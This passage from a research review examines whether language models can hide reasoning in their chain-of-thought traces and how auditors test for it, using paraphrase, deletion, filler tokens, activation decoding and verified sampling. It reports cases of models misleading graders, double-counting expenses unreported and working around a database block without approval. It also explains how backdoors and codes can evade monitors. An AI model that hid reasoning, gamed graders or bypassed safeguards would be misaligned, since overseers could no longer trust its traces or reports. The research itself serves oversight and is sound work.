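A paraphraser can also learn to translate a code instead of scrambling it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on their coin-flip traces with four code words. They rewarded it for making the traces useful to a model without the code, and penalised it when the original model's answers changed. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the steganographic gap between the two models. An overseer then gets a readable trace as well as a test result, but only on tasks whose answers they can check.

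### Deleting the trace

An auditor can also remove the trace and see whether the model still gets the answer, but it is hard to make a model answer without reasoning in writing. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, the model was free to reason in writing even when it was supposed to answer directly. The paper compares direct answers that were merely requested with forced ones, for which the researchers wrote the opening themselves and stopped the model almost at once. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points from written reasoning over the requested answers, and 16 points over the forced ones. An auditor who merely requested a direct answer could easily conclude that the trace hardly mattered when the model had only moved its reasoning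 into the answer.

A loss of accuracy after deletion can also mislead. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two questions in one prompt, rewarded it for answering the second correctly, and penalised it if a monitor found reasoning about the second question in the trace for the first. The trained model answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time, but only 94.4% when they removed the first trace. Replacing that whole trace with one random token restored the lost accuracy, so the model needed something in that position, but it didn't matter what. An auditor who had only deleted the trace might have concluded that it held hidden reasoning about the second question.

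The choice of replacement text also matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B could multiply four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy after seeing ten worked examples. When they put a list of animal names before each answer, accuracy fell to zero. The model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs. An auditor who replaced a real trace with that list would see the same drop whether or not the trace had encoded anything.

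### Room to compute

Deleting part of a trace removes any information the words held, but it also removes the computation the model could do while processing them. For every token, a model calculates internal values that it can use at later tokens. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog explains that a model can therefore work on a question while processing the tokens after it, even if they are a fixed string of numbers, and use the results when it answers. Such filler tokens should be useless before the question, because the values calculated at a token can't depend on later tokens.

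Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Models trained specifically with filler could benefit on some tasks, and the researchers warned against assuming that larger models would be as limited as existing ones.

By late 2025 the limitation had gone. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Adding filler such as "1 2 3" raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. The gain stayed almost the same when Greenblatt deleted the sentence explaining the filler or described the filler as a distraction, which suggests that it didn't come from a hint in the prompt.

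In July 2026 Baherwani and colleagues published a larger study of 13 models. They gave each model ten worked examples and placed the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. The results varied a good deal:

| Model | Arithmetic, without filler | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, without filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
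| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The largest apparent gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but it is probably inflated. The model disobeyed the instruction and reasoned in writing in about 90% of its answers. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, which may have left mainly the easier problems. They could measure this effect with Opus 4.5. Its accuracy on arithmetic was 67% when it wrote its own filler and they discarded the disobedient answers, but 57% to 58% when they prevented it from reasoning in writing.

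They also tested whether filler could help a model do something that didn't appear in its trace. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It answered "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its accuracy on the other multiplications held up. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder conditions. The result is modest, because the model had explicit instructions to apply the condition and could check it without multiplying, since a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. But no test of the filler text could have revealed the extra computation, because the text was the same for every question.

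The location of the filler mattered, as predicted in the Redwood discussion. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" after a multiplication question, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points. When they put the filler before the question, the model gained only 1.6 points on multiplication and did slightly worse on arithmetic than with no filler.

Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler, however. With no worked examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then altered the model's internal connections so that it could not use anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, while processing the filler. Accuracy was still 60.7%, so the numbers must have helped in some way other than giving the model room to work on the question, perhaps by changing how it distributed its attention.

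### Separating stored content from room to compute

To tell the two apart, an auditor can replace a trace with irrelevant text of the same length. This removes the content but leaves the model roughly as many tokens to compute with. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine this replacement with deletion and paraphrase. They measure how each change affects the probability that the model gives its original answer, and they expect a different pattern for each way of using a trace:

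| How the model uses the trace | Delete it | Paraphrase it | Replace it with an irrelevant trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in plain language | Probability falls | Little change | Probability falls |
| Reasoning in a code | Probability falls | Probability falls | Probability falls |
| Computing internally while writing filler | Probability falls | Little change | Little change |
| Justifying an answer it already has | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

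If the original answer has probability p after the model's own trace and q after the change, the score for deletion or replacement is:

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The score is near zero if the change has no effect and near one if it makes the answer much less probable. The paraphrase score has the opposite sign. A drop in the answer's probability from 90% to 20% gives 0.88, but a drop from 99.9% to 90% gives 0.98, even though the model would still nearly always give the same answer. An auditor should therefore also look at the change in accuracy.

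Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that they had trained to misuse their traces. One version reasoned in code words, another wrote about an unrelated problem before answering, and a third received the correct answer in its prompt and wrote a justification for it. Across three kinds of puzzle, paraphrase identified the version that used code words, replacement identified the one that wrote about an unrelated problem, and deletion identified the one that justified the answer it was given. But the paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, so testing only the finished model might miss a code that an earlier test would have detected.

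The coded model also had the full codebook in its prompt during these tests. A model whose key exists only in its weights might react differently to a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other measures are also limited, because a model trained heavily on one format may do badly with any unfamiliar trace. A fall in probability may therefore show only that the trace was unfamiliar. They allow for this by comparing each trained version with the original model, which works if the original was reasoning normally.

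An auditor can make an edited trace less unusual for the model by keeping the model's own vocabulary and breaking only the trace's connection with the question. Roger and Greenblatt did this with their control model, which began with one of the 18 coded sentences at random and gained nothing from it. With a model that is already trained, the auditor could swap in a trace the model wrote for a different question of the same kind. If the answer changed to match the other question, the words would have to carry content. A stricter check would be to alter a single encoded value and see whether the answer changes as expected from the code.

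Swapping filler text between questions has no effect, because the text is identical for every question, but the model's internal values at those positions differ. *Reading Between the Dots* transplanted the stored values at the filler positions from one question to another in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the models' answers swapped accordingly. This shows that the models had stored content specific to each question during the filler, and that this content was absent from the text.

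## Evidence from the model's weights and internal activity

Willy's difficulty is that Alice and Bob share a key he has never seen. A model that hides reasoning steps in a trace and reads them back later is both the sender and the receiver. Whatever it uses to decode them must be in its prompt or its weights, because nothing else carries over from one run to the next. An auditor with full access has both, and therefore has the key.

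An investigator can use the key to an encoded trace without understanding it, for example by giving the trace back to the model and scoring its answers, as Anwar and colleagues do. Reading the key itself is much harder, because it is an unknown part of the model's billions of weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

The argument covers only messages that the model itself reads. If the recipient is a person or another model, the weights only need to contain a way to encode the message. With public-key encryption, a sender can write messages that she cannot decrypt, so even a complete understanding of the weights might not let the auditor recover the payload.

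### What undetectable backdoors prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain a mechanism that full access does not reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans, and the company plants a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can then get an application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

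One of their constructions works for any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which one key produces signatures and another checks them. The altered classifier checks each application for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone who can only submit applications can't feasibly find one that the altered classifier answers differently from the original. An auditor who reads the code might notice the signature check, but would find only the checking key, which can't produce signatures.

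A second construction escapes detection by an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard. It covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It is not known whether anyone could do the same to a large language model.

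These theorems show that full access to a model doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden mechanism, but two of their conditions don't fit a model that has learned to encode its reasoning. The first is that a malicious trainer chooses the random numbers and keeps a secret. A code that emerges by accident during reinforcement learning involves no such trainer, although a developer could plant one deliberately. The second is that the backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs, so the auditor's tests almost never trigger it. A model that encodes its reasoning has to use its decoder in the traces the auditor is examining, and the auditor can record its internal activity as it does.

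### Recovering reasoning written in ROT-13

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether a model's internal activity reveals the meaning of an encoded trace to someone who doesn't have the cipher. To create a model that reasoned in cipher, they collected responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model. They converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13, which turns "capital" into "pncvgny", and left the final answers in English. They then fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples.

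The test consisted of 50 questions about state capitals. One asked for the capital of the first female American astronaut's home state. To answer, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for small spelling mistakes, the right person appeared in its encoded traces 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%.

To decode the traces, Fang and Marks used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation, which each layer revises. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. While the model was spelling out a word in ROT-13, the highest-scoring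 token in its middle and later layers was often the English word. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

Fang and Marks then automated the decoding. They took the favoured token at every position in layer 58, deleted repetitions and kept only tokens that scored above a threshold. For one question, this produced text such as "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". They gave the text to a small language model, told the model that the transcript was corrupted and asked it to reconstruct the original paragraph. A larger model then rated the similarity between the reconstruction and the true English text from 0 to 10.

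Layer 58 scored much higher than layer 40, and the threshold improved the score significantly. Fang and Marks plot these scores but don't give the numbers, and they describe the accuracy as "substantial". The 72% and other percentages above measure how well the model reasoned in ROT-13, not how well Fang and Marks decoded that reasoning.

The reconstructions also contained errors. In one trace, the model correctly identified the US secretary of state in 2009 as Hillary Clinton, serving under Barack Obama. The logit lens produced "Cond" several times as well as Clinton's name, and the small model turned this into a passage about Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush. For another trace, the small model wrote that Sally Ride was born in Sacramento, which the trace never stated. An auditor who saw only the fluent paragraph could not tell which parts came from the activations and which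 the small model added.

Fang and Marks call the procedure fully unsupervised, but they identified layer 58 as the best by comparing each layer with the correct translation. This matters little, because an auditor without the translation could try all 80 layers. That would add only about six bits to the choices counted in the chance-match bound, and a readable account of the right question contains far more structure than that.

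The choice of cipher is a more serious limitation. ROT-13 is common on the internet, so the model was almost certainly trained on it before the experiment. *All Code, No Thought*, a study of 28 ciphers and up to 10 models, found that leading models reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as ROT-13, but even they struggle with obscure ones. Their accuracy in a cipher correlates with how common it is in their training data. Fang and Marks's model may therefore have reasoned in English and translated each word into ROT-13 as it wrote. They acknowledge that their light fine-tuning on English traces converted to ROT-13 makes this more likely, and that a code learned through reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly.

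Each word encoded in ROT-13 also has one English equivalent for the logit lens to show. If a model instead wrote "So" for yes and "Thus" for no, the lens might show only "So" and "Thus", since those are the words the model is about to write. And a trace in ROT-13 is obviously encoded, so the experiment measures how well an auditor can read a code after finding it.

An auditor who can guess what the payload is about can look for it directly. Fang and Marks recorded the model's activation for the words "Sally Ride", subtracted the average for unrelated words and compared the result with the activations during the encoded trace. The similarity rose where the trace discussed her. An auditor who had solved a puzzle himself could look for its intermediate results in the same way, even if the trace appeared to be about something else.

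Comparing a model's activity before and after training gives limited evidence of hidden content. *Believe it or Not* examined a model trained to conceal its use of hints. Two internal features were active on every prompt tested and never in the original model, so they could have been part of a hiding mechanism. But the tools could not distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes in format, because the signal specific to the hint was about a tenth the size of the total change from training.

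### Putting activations into words

The logit lens can produce only single tokens. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to reproduce h. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make the reconstruction more accurate. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

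FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

The autoencoders in the study reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Anthropic has used them to look for information that a model's trace leaves out. In one case from the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, the task instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's text never mentioned.

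Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports several more cases. In an expense audit, two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would include both and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total and no note. In another task, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a production database. The model used a workaround, and the readings just before this referred to approval the user had not given.

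Anthropic found these cases by having a Claude-based investigator search transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and the system card gives no error rate for the readings.

These cases suggest that the model's activations held information that its trace omitted. Even if every reading were correct, they would not be examples of steganography, because a trace can omit information without encoding it. To show that the expense trace had a payload, an auditor would also have to find wording that varied with the model's expectations about the grader, and show that the model used that wording later.

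### How researchers check the readings

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to regenerate the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

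The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. They train towards the same goal, which doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. As with reasoning traces, these tests don't exclude a code that survives paraphrase.

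Editing an explanation tests whether it describes something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The intervention worked only about half the time. When it did, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

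The researchers could also check the readings against a model with a known secret, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Auditing agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. But the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, so searching the wrong layer can miss the secret.

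Unspoken beliefs in ordinary models can't be compared with a correct answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether explanations that mentioned being tested became more common when they should. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of flagged transcripts.

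On real coding sessions, they flagged two of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 12%. If a similar search for payloads flagged 4% of clean traces and caught every encoded one, its likelihood ratio would be 25, so a flag would raise a prior of one in 1,000 to only about 2%. The search also misses cases. On an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did, and it sometimes found nothing even at tokens next to an explicit remark about being tested.

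The readings often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, because these could be verified, and found false ones at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly constant during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the reading included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

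Other researchers have found the same weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites Anurin's finding that publicly released autoencoders largely summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that some of the invention occurs because the verbaliser is itself a language model and tends to produce plausible text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, but found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

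An auditor should therefore treat a reading such as "the grader is lenient" as a lead to investigate, however vivid it is, since a false reading is about as likely to impress a reader as a true one. The reading becomes much stronger evidence about what the model computed if it recurs and editing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Recording the random draws

Interpreting activations is useful only if the model itself produced the payload. The cryptographic schemes described earlier rely on a program outside the model that controls which tokens are sampled. A developer can rule out or at least limit such a program by fixing and recording the random seed used for sampling.

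Many systems sample by adding a random number to each candidate token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the random seed can repeat the calculation. If the server returned "Thus" where the calculation gives "So", either something interfered with the sampling or the two computers calculated slightly different scores.

Small differences of this kind are common. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one the model picks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop attackers who had taken control of a server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, they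 found that rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined.

Their verifier runs the model again on a trusted computer and estimates how likely each token was, given the seed. If it would accept only one token at some position, an attacker can hide nothing there. If it would accept two, he can hide one bit, and in general the limit for a whole response is:

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ (number of tokens the verifier would accept at position t)

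With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, this comes to 0.02 bits per token, or 200 bits in a trace of 10,000 tokens. This estimate is simplified, and an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A 10,000-token trace would produce up to 100 false alarms at the first rate and about one at the second.

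A rule that raises an alarm at the first suspicious token will eventually flag every honest server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine evidence across responses instead. They first measure how often honest responses contain a mismatch that a near-tie would not easily explain. The monitor's score starts at 1, rises after each response with such a mismatch and falls after each response without one. The rises and falls are balanced so that an honest server's score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's theorem, the probability that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is then at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurements gives a total false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

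The researchers simulated two attackers. One doesn't know the seed, so his mismatches occur in places where mismatches are rare in honest output. The other knows the seed and changes a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

| Model | Mismatched tokens on an honest server | Median responses to catch attacker without seed | Highest rate tested for attacker with seed | Share caught within 250 responses |
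|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests, but it never caught the attacker who sent 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, the attacker could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the method can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot prevent the theft of small secrets. The guarantee also depends on the prompts and equipment matching those used to measure the honest server.

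The main limitation for an auditor of reasoning traces is that the scheme gives no defence if leaking the weights is the model's own intended behaviour, as Rinberg and colleagues write in a footnote. The same applies to a code that the model has learned. If the weights make "Thus" more probable when the hidden bit is 1, the trusted computer will calculate the same probabilities and draw the same word, so the trace will pass.

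A successful replay is still useful because the model does not control its random draws. Apart from the small leak that rounding allows, any payload must come from the probabilities the model assigns, which the auditor can now read directly. Under the perfectly secure code for "So" and "Thus", the probability of "Thus" is 80% for a hidden 1 and zero for a hidden 0. Cachin's limit applies only to the text, but the auditor can also see the probability jump between those two values, which Willy could not.

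A clean model's probabilities also change with the context, so the jumps alone would not prove a code exists. The auditor could change an irrelevant word near the start of the trace and recalculate the probabilities. If the model scrambled its payload using the opening of the trace, the edit would often flip the hidden bit and move the probability of "Thus" from one extreme to the other. In a clean model, the edit should usually change that probability only slightly, but the auditor would have to measure the typical change on models he had reason to think were clean.

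## Tests of whether models can reason in hidden form

A suspicious pattern in a trace is stronger evidence of hidden reasoning if the model is known to be capable of it. If the model lacks that ability, noise is the better explanation, however odd the trace looks. In 2023 Roger and Greenblatt called for tests of this ability, which they considered dangerous, and several groups have since run them.

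Test results affect the auditor's prior odds. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can reason in hidden form, and that a model with this ability would use it in 1% of its traces. His prior is then one trace in 1,000. Suppose also that a test would reveal the ability in 80% of models that have it. If the test doesn't reveal it, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2%, and the prior to about one trace in 4,600. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 95 would then raise the probability of a payload to only 2%, compared with 9% under the original prior.

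The weak point in this calculation is the 80% figure, because nobody knows how often such tests miss an ability a model has.

### Three behaviours, three ways of teaching them

Schulz and colleagues compared how easily models learn steganographic messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. They turned off the models' normal reasoning traces and had them hide the work in ordinary answers, so that poor control over a trace could not explain a failure. For steganographic reasoning, a model had to answer an everyday question while using the formatting of its answer to record the intermediate results of a second problem. For messaging, the researchers supplied those results, and the model only had to hide them. For encoded reasoning, the model wrote its intermediate results in code words without having to answer another question.

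The two hidden problems were simple. In one, the model kept a running total but recorded only the remainder after dividing by 2 or 3. A model can work this out internally by processing many numbers in parallel, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the text. The other was a shell game in which the model tracked a ball under five moving cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed size cannot do this internally if the sequence of moves is long enough, but the theory doesn't show whether ten moves are enough.

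As a baseline, the researchers had each model answer the hidden problem without written reasoning. If a model did no better with hidden reasoning, it was probably not using the hidden text.

They first prompted eight leading models with a description of the code and worked examples. Several could hide a given message accurately without the monitoring model flagging the text as suspicious. In the shell game, GPT-5.5 beat its baseline with encoded reasoning, but no model beat its baseline with steganographic reasoning. Giving GPT-5.5 more examples didn't help.

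Next they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to track a value with two possible states through five steps. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. With steganographic reasoning, it still encoded only 69% of the values correctly after 760 training steps, when guessing would give 50%. Even that average overstates its progress, because the model got the first value right but was near chance from the third onwards, and two correct values followed by three guesses would average 70%. When the researchers let it design its own code for a ten-step problem, its accuracy levelled off between 54% and 59%.

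Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces by chance, so the researchers also fine-tuned six models on answers that a program had encoded correctly. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly, or the final accuracy for runs that did not reach 95%.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
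|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% after 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the running total and 20% on the shell game. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging.

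Schulz and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because the model has to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer to another question, all within the computation available for one token. They did not test this explanation.

These results lower the odds of hidden reasoning but not of hidden messages. Models learned to send hidden messages under all three methods, so the results offer little reassurance to an auditor who suspects a model of passing information to another model or to a later run of itself.

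### The packing problem

Models learned steganographic reasoning when the visible task was a packing problem, in which they tried arbitrary combinations of items to find the most valuable set within a weight limit. Because the choice of combinations hardly matters, a model can use it to record hidden values without making the answer look strange.

With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 values of a hidden sequence correctly, while the other eight models' accuracy fell to chance before the end of the sequence. GPT-5.5's final answers to the hidden problem were 92% accurate, compared with 46% without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's encoding accuracy on a nine-step sequence from chance to 100% in about 20 training steps.

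The comparison between 92% and 46% is flawed because GPT-5.5 didn't write a packing answer in the baseline, so it had less text in which to compute as well as nowhere to store values. A better control would have it write the packing answer without encoding anything. *NEST* (2026), which tested 34 models, compared hidden reasoning with filler text and found no advantage. However, filler produced gains of only around 10 percentage points in the more reliable experiments described earlier, so it is unlikely to explain a 46-point gain by itself.

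In most of the reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for each value it hid correctly, which no developer would do by accident. So they repeated the packing experiment and rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem, reducing the reward if the monitor found the text suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. It had begun recording every intermediate value without being rewarded for it.

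This is the most worrying result in the study, because ordinary training also rewards final answers. But the prompt had described the code, so the experiment shows only that a model can adopt a code it knows about. It doesn't show that a model would invent one. The larger model also hid its work poorly. The monitor gave its answers an average suspicion score of 5.2 out of 10, compared with 1.2 at the end of the run that rewarded each hidden value.

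Packing problems are unusual, but Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents contain many arbitrary choices, such as the names a model gives to variables in a program. They recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

### Changing one hidden value

A model could work out the answer internally and record the intermediate values without ever reading them. To test for this, the researchers changed one value in a model's encoded text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Suppose the model is adding 4, 7, 2 and 5 and recording the remainder after dividing by 3. The researchers change the second value from 2 to 0:

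| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model continues from the altered value | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Model recalculates from the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that computes from its own text will add 2 to the false value and carry the error forward, while one that only writes down what it has already computed will return to the correct values.

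In the two successful reinforcement-learning runs on the packing problem, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. This is good evidence that those models were using the hidden text to compute.

The fine-tuned models gave more mixed results. When the researchers changed the first value in the running total, only 2.5% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's later values followed the error. The share rose to 45% when they changed the fourth value, and to between 80% and 95% when they changed later ones. The model could apparently recalculate a total of two or three numbers internally but had to rely on the text for longer ones. This would also explain why the failed runs encoded only the first few values correctly.

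Two models with the same training could also behave differently. On the running total, 53% of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24% returned to the correct total. For Nemotron-3-Super, 28% followed the error and 43% returned. Both models had learned to encode at least 95% of the values, so encoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

The check has limits. An altered text is unfamiliar to the model, so the result shows only whether the model relies on the text or its internal calculation when the two disagree. The researcher also has to know the code to make a precise change. An auditor who only suspects a code would first have to find a candidate, for example by matching the model's wording to the intermediate results of a puzzle the auditor has solved.

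### Earlier signs of hidden reasoning

Before this study, the best evidence that a prompted model could reason steganographically came from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* by Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025). They asked GPT-4.5 to track a value with two states while hiding its work in an answer to another question. Its accuracy was 75.6% with one subtle code and 75.5% with another, compared with 72.1% when it didn't encode anything.

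Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate this with seven models of similar ability, since GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the instructions for the codes explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding the same explanation to the baseline prompt raised the accuracy of six of the seven models by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. This increase accounted for the whole benefit of one code and about half the benefit of the other.

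Two models still gained from the second code, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But when the researchers decoded the models' answers, they recovered the hidden values no better than chance, so the models weren't using the code. One of the two models gained nothing from writing full answers without being told to encode, so extra room to compute doesn't explain the improvement either. The researchers suspect that trying to use a code makes a model work through the problem one step at a time, but they haven't tested this. An improvement over the baseline is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning unless the hidden values are in the text.

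The coin experiment by Skaf and colleagues passes this test, since the model's letters tracked the coin and changing the letters changed its answers. They also showed that a model can extend a code beyond the cases it trained on. When they penalised a model for using certain characters' names while it reasoned about stories, it began to use substitutes such as nicknames, even for characters whose names had never appeared in training.

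However, the models in both experiments only had to avoid forbidden strings, so they learned encoded reasoning rather than steganographic reasoning. Success was also unreliable, with only one of the three runs in the main coin experiment finding a working code within six hours. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a research note on this work, explains that most attempts stalled because the model either never found a code by chance or exploited the monitor instead.

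Models did poorly with obscure ciphers in *All Code, No Thought*, which makes it less likely that a model would reason in a private cipher unaided. The study did not test whether models could disguise such a cipher as ordinary prose.

### Control over the trace

A model that can hide reasoning in an answer may still be unable to do so in its trace, because models have had little control over how they write their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. The models complied 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

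Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, by more than a factor of ten in one small model. Telling models someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that control over traces was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It acknowledged that following a user's instructions is only a stand-in for what a model might do to serve its own hidden aims, and proposed using the test as an early warning.

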